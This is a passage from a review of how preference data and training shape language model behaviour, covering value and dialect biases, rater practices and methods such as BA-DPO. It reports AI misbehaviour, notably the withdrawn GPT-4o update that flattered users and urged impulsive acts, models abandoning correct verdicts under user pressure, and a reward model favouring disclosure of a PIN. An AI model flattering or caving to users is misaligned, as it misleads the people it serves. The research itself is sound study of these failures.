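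In every country, average scores clustered around the middle, with many people on each side. The 21 models answered the same prompts in English, and nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range, at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned less toward secular, self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

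Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because each person's score on a dimension reflects only about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected responses could easily average 0.35 or 0.65. But this noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way. Pretraining, earlier preference training or both could be responsible, and the survey was not designed to tell them apart.

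The survey also suggests that recruiting raters from more countries would not fill this gap. On these prompts, the two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries, while people within each country differed widely. Raters with a range of values are available almost anywhere, but they can express those values only if the responses they compare reflect them.

### Asking one model for different values

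Developers usually sample each response independently. When one model generated four responses this way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one reflected survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not consistently produce more varied values.

Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four responses together and told it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction named neither. If every independent response had the same small chance of being traditional, a set would need about 23 of them to have a 60% chance of including a traditional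 one.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers used PRISM's opening prompts to build three datasets that differed only in their responses. The first had responses that a single Llama model generated independently, the second had PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had responses that the Llama model generated together. GPT-4o labelled every pair according to a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained models on each dataset with several methods, including DPO and GRPO.

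Models trained on independent responses, even responses from 21 models, expressed the chosen value barely more often than the original models. Training on the varied responses led them to win about 70 to 90% of comparisons with the originals. Results also improved for secular and self-expression values, because the independent responses had rarely included a contrast to those values.

Because the prompts and the rater stayed the same, this is strong evidence that missing response differences caused the failure. It is weaker evidence about human labels, because GPT-4o judged one value at a time, while human raters also weigh accuracy, length and tone. GPT-4o also scored the trained models, so some of the gain could reflect its particular standard for what counts as traditional.

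The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each opening prompt, raters chose among three responses written together and one default response. At least ten raters judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree about the same responses.

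Deliberate variety can create accidental patterns, such as the dataset's penalty for mentioning sustainability. An instruction to vary values also doesn't ensure that responses differ in other ways, such as how they express uncertainty.

### English habits in Polish models

A habit that both responses share can spread during preference training even if no rater favours it. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) describes a possible case in PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. In a Polish email, the line after a greeting such as "Szanowny Panie," starts with a lowercase letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. Early versions of the models mixed Polish and English conventions. Fewer than 100 well-written example emails were enough to teach them the Polish ones.

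The English habits then returned during preference training, along with some grammar and vocabulary errors. That stage used more than 40,000 items that people had rated or ranked, with responses from various open models. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the problem to preferred responses that came from models trained mostly on English.

The training method may have contributed. The team got its best results with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model both to imitate the chosen response and to favour it over the rejected one. If both responses put a comma after "Pozdrawiam" ("Regards"), the comparison shows no preference about the comma, but imitating the chosen response still makes the model more likely to use one.

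Coverage, raters and pretraining could all have contributed to the errors. The raters may have accepted English punctuation in answers that were otherwise better, and the PLLuM models started from base models trained largely on other languages. The report that the errors returned includes no counts. Scores on a test of Polish language and culture rose slightly after preference training, though Pęzik and colleagues note that longer answers may have helped. Training again after correcting only the punctuation in the chosen responses would show how much those responses contributed to the errors.

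### Preferences stated in the prompt

A reward model might cope with gaps in its data if it could follow a user's stated preference. *RMGAP*, a benchmark by Zhou and Li (2026), tests whether reward models can do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In one task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition goes with a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a casual, wordy one.

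The best of 24 reward models picked the better-suited answer in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among all four answers, the best model was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many models also ranked the answers differently when the request was reworded. The most accurate model on pairs gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

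These results fit the idea that reward models learn to score general quality because the user's stated style seldom decides the label in their training data. But Zhou and Li did not vary the training data, so they can't show that coverage is the cause. Model size does not seem to be the main limit, since a 235-billion-parameter model did no better on pairs than the best 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the errors may also come from the test items, since language models wrote the prompts and answers, and some answers may suit more than one prompt.

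### Dialects and languages

Reward models are also less accurate on some varieties of English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, both in the original mainstream American English and converted to African American English. The conversion used grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One item asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly favoured the refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured an answer that gave 1234.

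All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English answers than to the converted versions, even when the prompt was in African American English. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their translations, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two had no clear preference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike the text that reward models usually score. But reviewers rated the spelling changes in the converted text as only moderately natural, so some of the four-point drop may be a reaction to odd-looking text. Converting the same items with equally odd changes that belong to no dialect would test this.

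Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest that this partly explains the models' bias against the dialect. If so, prejudiced raters are a less likely explanation, because raters had few chances to mark the dialect down. With few labels, a reward model has to rely on its pretraining data, where the dialect may also be scarce. Researchers also can't tell from so few labels what speakers of the dialect want. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

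An earlier comparison suggests that dialect gaps can open before preference training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English and had to name the secret word. Before any tuning, accuracy was 5 to 8% and differed by about one point between dialects. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

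Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. In one case, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference training changed the results much less. Pretraining could still be the underlying cause, because the untuned models failed nearly every item, which would have made a difference hard to detect.

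Coverage during fine-tuning had a clearer effect on performance in languages other than English. About 13% of the examples used to fine-tune Tülu 2 were not in English, mostly by accident, and the model improved at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. It got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples out of more than a million.

Ryan and colleagues also found a bias in a reward model that did not seem to carry over to the language model tuned with it. They collected 554 opinion questions about countries from Reddit. On average, the Starling reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. In a separate example, it gave higher scores to a chatbot that claimed to be from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to be from the Middle East or Africa.

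## Evidence from deployed models

A bias in a reward model does not always reach the language model tuned with it, so claims about released models need separate evidence. Fully tracing a model's habit to preference data requires showing that the labels favoured the habit, that it grew when the model learned from those labels, and that it would not have grown without them. None of the best-known cases has evidence for all three.

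### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the harm. The next day, it began restoring an earlier version.

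OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

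A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favor it. These figures are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

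Thumbs ratings also differ from the labels in most preference datasets because the user usually wrote the prompt and judges one response without seeing an alternative. Shapira and colleagues expect raters to reward agreement most under these conditions.

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used it. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on such a test. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of those used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

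OpenAI had access to the training data and reward signals, so its account deserves some weight. But it called the explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report how often flattering answers got a thumbs-up, or any results from retraining the model without that signal. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. The case is good evidence that user feedback contributed to the shift, but it gives little indication of how much.

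### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a less serious habit in more detail. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors.

The creature words clustered in responses to users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with the words.

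During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it used model-written responses as examples for later fine-tuning. Many of the examples used for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

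This evidence is stronger than the evidence for GPT-4o, because OpenAI measured what the reward signal favored and watched the habit grow. However, it traces the habit only to a reward signal, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that signal came from human raters, a model or a written rubric. OpenAI also removed the signal and filtered the training data together, so a later drop in goblin mentions would not show how much each change contributed.

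### Words that models overuse

Researchers outside the companies have tried to explain why models favour words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did.

In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training promotes words that language models overuse. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and to the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned on example answers and preferences. Each version continued the abstracts, writing more than two million words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in Instruct, and "nuanced"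 rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but that percentage is very imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice.

To find out whether people prefer text with these words, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000. "Revolutionize", up 1,160%, added 1.16 to the score, while "of", up 2%, added 0.002. They then chose the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score among versions of similar length. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

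The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they removed people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. People preferred the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treats the ratings as independent, though they came from about 213 people judging 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward report a highly significant result from a second test, which allows for differences between people and pairs. But that test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap this large from 50% would arise by chance about one time in eight.

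A real preference of this size would also not easily explain the rise in word use. In the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10. At an optimisation strength of 10, ideal tuning would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by 2.6, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. Raters may like some individual words much more than the average word. But they did not seem to like "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. When the word-heavy version contained it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time. By 2025 people may have learned to associate the word with AI.

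Fine-tuning on example answers is another possible source. Juzek and Ward set it aside because nobody had shown that it causes overuse, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) later suggested that it can. The study includes a test of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a saved copy after each training stage. The base model never produced "serendipity" in about 200 requests to pick a word. After fine-tuning on examples, the model produced it 14% of the time, which fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a small rise and missed the reduction during preference training.

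### Is regional English the source?

According to a popular theory, language models picked up the word "delve" from raters in Africa. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises the journalist Alex Hern's version, in which companies hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary, and the models learn that vocabulary.

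In 2024 Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in collections of regional English and found no sign that any variety used them especially often. But most of the collections have only about a million words, so a difference in a rare word might not show up. The 2025 experiment can't settle the question either, because it had no raters from Britain or the United States for comparison. It also excluded every text containing "delve", to avoid a backlash against the word.

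Scale AI, which supplies raters to many AI companies, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi (2026) used this change in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, comparing two-word phrases from each model, before and after post-training, with those in Nigerian and American writing. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian English tends to.

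Nigerian involvement is an inference, because Meta has not said who rated its models' responses. The two models also had different fine-tuning data. The American collection may be less formal than the Nigerian one, since its distinctive phrases included "do you", "i was" and "and then", which sound like conversation or fiction. Chooi's result could therefore reflect a change in formality unrelated to nationality.

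The counts for "delve" give the theory little support. The word was about four times as common in the Nigerian collection as in the American one, but that ratio is based on five uses in about 400,000 words. Post-training raised the count from one to seven in Llama 2 and from two to twelve in Llama 3.1. If Nigerian raters were the main cause, the count should have risen much less in the model that Meta probably tuned without them. Chooi draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

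Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations for the overused words. Raters tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Raters in a hurry may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. Either explanation could apply in any country.

### Tuning to public votes

Developers can use LMArena to see how public voters respond to a model before releasing it. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one it released for download. LMArena later described the entry as customised for human preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch, and that LMArena let some companies choose which scores to publish.

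Picking the highest-scoring of many variants raises a developer's score even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If 27 identical copies had margins of error like those two, about 20 points each, the highest-scoring one would typically score around 20 points too high. When the variants do differ, choosing the highest score also selects for whatever voters like, including the formatting and compliance described earlier, so a developer can adapt a model to voters without training on any votes.

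Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the site. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three equally large data mixtures and had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
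|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Part of the gain may come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from the votes. The judge was also a model, with its own preferences.

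The Llama 4 case therefore shows that Meta had the means and a motive to fit a model to voters' preferences, but Singh and colleagues do not establish what Meta changed in its entry or which data it used. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though their main training result comes from a controlled experiment that others could repeat.

### Values inherited from pretraining

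A rival explanation for many habits is that they come from pretraining and preference labels only fail to remove them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

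One developer used the same preference data to build a reward model on Gemma and another on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The language models they were built on differed in the same way, even before post-training.

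To test whether labels could remove the gap, the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 labels removed most of it. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 labels. Another team's pair kept a large gap after more than 630,000 labels, possibly because its training method deliberately preserved features of the original language models.

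Few preference pairs may contrast freedom with love, which could explain why the gap lasts. A lean toward either value can affect RLHF twice, since the base policy and the reward model may both have inherited it. However, Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers and did not tune a chatbot with their reward models to see whether its advice changed.

If labels favoured both sides equally, a model would keep its base policy's preference for one side, because equal scores leave the base policy's odds unchanged. Suppose a base policy takes one side 90% of the time. At an optimisation strength of 5, about 61% of labels would have to favour the other side for the trained model to take each side equally often.

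In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings by fine-tuning them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. DPO on a balanced dataset left the leanings almost unchanged, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to shift. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset removed the lean in all eleven copies. The answers came from survey majorities, so the experiment shows how the training methods behave but not what raters choose.

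### The same model at each stage of training

Comparing one model before and after preference training is the most direct way to separate the two explanations. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* (2025) with four Llama and Qwen models and 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effects. Fine-tuning on one dataset of real conversations raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training.

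Preference training on UltraFeedback changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both responses express nearly the same values. Preference training did change the models' stances when it used artificial pairs that differed clearly in values. Their conclusion that preference training rarely changes stances with standard data is a little strong, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

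*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks sycophancy in 30 open models through 741 checkpoints. In one example, a user admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and the user then disagrees. They measure how much more often the model drops the verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark.

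Before post-training began, most models were already more likely to drop a verdict when the user disagreed with it. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of this by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus, most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 models, post-training as a whole typically changed the effect of disagreement by 11 points, in either direction.

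Post-training had much more influence over which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for each finished model from its earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B, using the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning removed 53% of the remaining error, and using the one after DPO removed 92%. For the version trained to reason at length, the figures were 89% and 91%. A late checkpoint will resemble the finished model whatever the cause, so the change between the two stages matters more than the 92%. By that measure, preference training substantially changed which questions the Instruct model gave in on but had little effect on the reasoning model.

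These results suggest that preference labels don't create sycophancy from nothing. The thumbs data may still have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a reward that favours agreement can make a model that already tends to agree much more sycophantic. Inherited sycophancy alone also doesn't explain a sudden change between two versions of GPT-4o well, since each update involved new post-training.

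### Why outsiders can rarely settle the matter

To trace a model's habit to its raters, an outsider would need the labels and guidelines, some information about who the raters were, and checkpoints from just before and after preference training. Ideally they would also retrain the model with different labels. Juzek and Ward note that even developers who release their models keep most of this private. Meta, for example, published only the base and finished versions of Llama, so the studies of overused words can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the fine-tuning before it.

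Fully open models solve only part of the problem, because their labels may not come from people. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of OLMo 3's preference pairs rank an answer from a large Qwen model above one from a much smaller model without using a judge. The other half contain judged answers from about a dozen models. A change during OLMo 3's preference training is therefore evidence about the method and the models that wrote the answers, but only weak evidence about human raters.

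Open models may also lack the pattern that needs explaining. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a stock Mandarin construction that appeared 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models' output and 0.9 times in human writing. In ten of twelve open checkpoints, including versions taken after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it appeared fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. The construction became common in the commercial models during training that only their developers can inspect.

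## Practices for collecting and correcting preference data

Developers have the labels, guidelines and checkpoints that outsiders lack, so they are best placed to prevent or correct a bias. They can act before raters see any responses, while raters label them, or when they train a model on the labels.

| When | Practice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Datasheets and published guidelines | Proposed; some developers publish them |
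| Before collection | Recruitment quotas | Tested in simulations |
| Before collection | Public input into principles | Tried by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| During collection | Rater identifiers and individual labels | Used in a few public datasets |
| During collection | A "no preference" option | Used in some datasets; effect on models unclear |
| During collection | Repeated items and performance pay | Analysed mathematically |
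| During collection | Audits for strain among raters | Proposed |
| During training | A separate term for rater bias | Tested with simulated and real raters |
| During training | Separate models for groups or individuals | Tested |
| During training | Model raters, principles and rubrics | Widely used |

### Documents, quotas and public input

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet that explains why its creators made it, what it contains and how they collected it. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 proposal from researchers at Google, adds questions about crowdworkers, including who they were, what they earned and why they disagreed. Such a record can show where a bias came from, though it doesn't correct the bias. If Meta had named the countries where its raters lived, for example, researchers would not have had to guess whether Nigerians rated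 Llama 2's answers.

A preference dataset should also include a copy of the guidelines its raters used, because guidelines change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Labels collected under an earlier version may follow different priorities.

The PRISM simulations give some support to recruitment quotas, because representative groups tended to choose better models for the whole US sample than groups of men did. But separate quotas for each characteristic can leave very few raters with a given combination of characteristics. If half of 200 raters are women and 6% are East Asian, the pool will contain only about six East Asian women, and DICES found clear differences for some such combinations. Quotas also don't help when neither response has what a rater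 prefers. Raters can express that preference only if the responses are more varied.

Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team selected rules based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. The model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic alignment but notes that it is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone.

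Good overall performance doesn't show that the public's principles had the intended effects. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained in this way follows any specific principle.

*What are human values* (2024) tested an alternative to simple voting on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. Participants judged which values were wiser for a given situation. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers had not defined who counted as an expert. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the result was fair. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, and a model trained on the values might still apply them badly.

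In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

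We can't easily tell whether 80% is high, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how often participants agreed with one another. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data before the exercise, so it may have matched participants partly because it had learned what people like, rather than because the Spec reflects their views.

Researchers and a model then used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change for further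 research and product work.

OpenAI notes that participants judged individual answers without weighing broader effects such as mass persuasion. That is a reasonable ground for not adopting every popular request, but it meant that OpenAI made the final decision. OpenAI also didn't check the final wording with participants, so the changes may not match what participants meant.

### Labels that keep more information

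If a dataset stores every label with a code for the rater, researchers can check whether raters disagreed and whether one rater always favoured long answers, which they can't do from the majority verdict alone. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) describes MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified raters, as one of the few public preference datasets to store labels this way.

A "no preference" option can keep raters' habits from being recorded as preferences. Suppose 40% of raters have no view about a pair and pick the longer response 70% of the time when they have to choose, while the other 60% are evenly split. The labels will favour the longer response by 58% to 42%. If the raters without a view chose "no preference" instead, the remaining labels would split evenly.

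Letting raters mark a tie has drawbacks. Tired raters can use this option to avoid difficult pairs, and standard Bradley-Terry training does not model ties. Ferrara and colleagues, for instance, removed ties from MultiPref before training.

### Checking and paying raters

Companies often check raters against an expert's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works poorly when reasonable people disagree, and propose giving raters some of the same pairs twice instead. In their model, a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The chances that a label matches the expert's label, or the rater's own second label, are:

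- match with the expert = (1 + c × η) / 2
- match with the rater's own label = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way, and δ is the chance that a careful rater's second answer is effectively a guess. If careful raters and the expert each pick response A 60% of the time, c is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.04. A perfectly careful rater then matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips coins. With δ at 0.1, the careful rater matches their own earlier label 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper. To estimate η equally well, a company would need at least 500 times as many expert checks as repeated items.

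Real pairs are often less evenly matched. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to work reasonably well on three of the four datasets they studied. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so an expert who checked a few hundred of them would be redoing a large share of the rater's work.

Repeating items identifies raters who choose at random, but not those with a consistent bias. Someone who always picks the longer response will match their earlier labels every time. If the company pays for consistency, raters have a reason to adopt such a rule, because it takes less effort than reading the responses. Companies also need to check whether an irrelevant feature predicts each rater's choices.

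The formula for repeated items also assumes that a rater who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If attention varies independently between the two ratings, η should be squared. Expected consistency for a rater who is careful 80% of the time then falls from 86% to about 79%, so a company using the original formula would underestimate that rater's care.

Liu and colleagues also compare paying raters a fixed bonus for passing a test with paying them an amount that rises steadily with their test score. They measure how far each method falls short of the ideal result, in which the company could observe effort directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for rising pay. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would therefore reduce the shortfall by about 56% with the bonus and 75% with rising pay.

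A bonus works less well because extra effort matters only near the pass mark. No other payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate, but the theorem assumes that only effort varies. Higher pay would not correct a bias in a rater who is already trying hard.

### A hypothesis about stress

Working conditions could bias many raters' labels in the same direction if the raters share an employer, a schedule and similar content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may prefer responses that offer immediate comfort, validate the user's feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice. Raters might bring this strain from other work, such as labelling violent material, or develop it while judging conversations about abuse and self-harm.

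Agreement checks could make the problem look like an improvement. Suppose raters normally pick the comforting response half the time and strain raises this to 65%. Two independent raters would then agree 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. Testing a reward model on new labels from the same raters would not reveal the shift either, because those labels would contain it.

This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that it has affected any model. Researchers have documented strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The framework makes five predictions:

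- Raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- Affected models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation, relative to advice, when a user is distressed.
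- Affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal when a message is borderline, such as a hint of suicidal thoughts.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early validation appears, how often the model hedges and how much of the answer redirects the user to other help.

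A planned pilot would test whether these measures are reliable by applying them to three training stages of Tulu 3. It couldn't test how stress affects people, because GPT-4o supplied the preference labels for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons.

Most of the predictions would be weak evidence even if they came true, because a relaxed rater may also want a chatbot to comfort a grieving user and answer a factual question plainly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their prediction with an alternative in which warmth rises equally on all prompts, but few developers would aim for that. The first prediction is more informative because it concerns the raters themselves. A company could test it by following individual raters over time and checking whether their choices change as they see more distressing material, while keeping the topic and guidelines constant. A controlled experiment could vary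 stress directly, though it would need ethical review.

### Separating bias from quality with BA-DPO

When a developer already suspects a particular bias, training can try to leave it out. The method BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, adds a term for each rater's bias to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + θ × g)))

As before, d is the difference in score. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and g is 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. The rater's bias towards the attribute is θ. Training estimates θ while adjusting the language model, and the finished model doesn't use θ.

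The extra term changes how much each label affects training. If two responses have equal scores and the rater's bias is 1, a win for the response with the attribute gets about 54% of its usual weight, because bias partly explains it, while a win for the other response gets 146%. Pairs in which both responses or neither have the attribute get their usual weight.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on a bias they had planted. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback and signed each response with a name that suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a White person. Sixty simulated raters labelled the pairs. On average, the raters had a bias of about 1 towards names suggesting women and Black people, enough to turn an even split into 73 to 27. One group of 20 raters instead favoured names suggesting White people over those suggesting Black people.

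The table shows how often the models signed with a favoured type of name. The BA-DPO column gives results for the version with a single θ shared by all raters. Group-DRO gives more weight to groups for which the model performs poorly.

| Model and name type | Before | DPO | BA-DPO | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, women's names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 92.7% |
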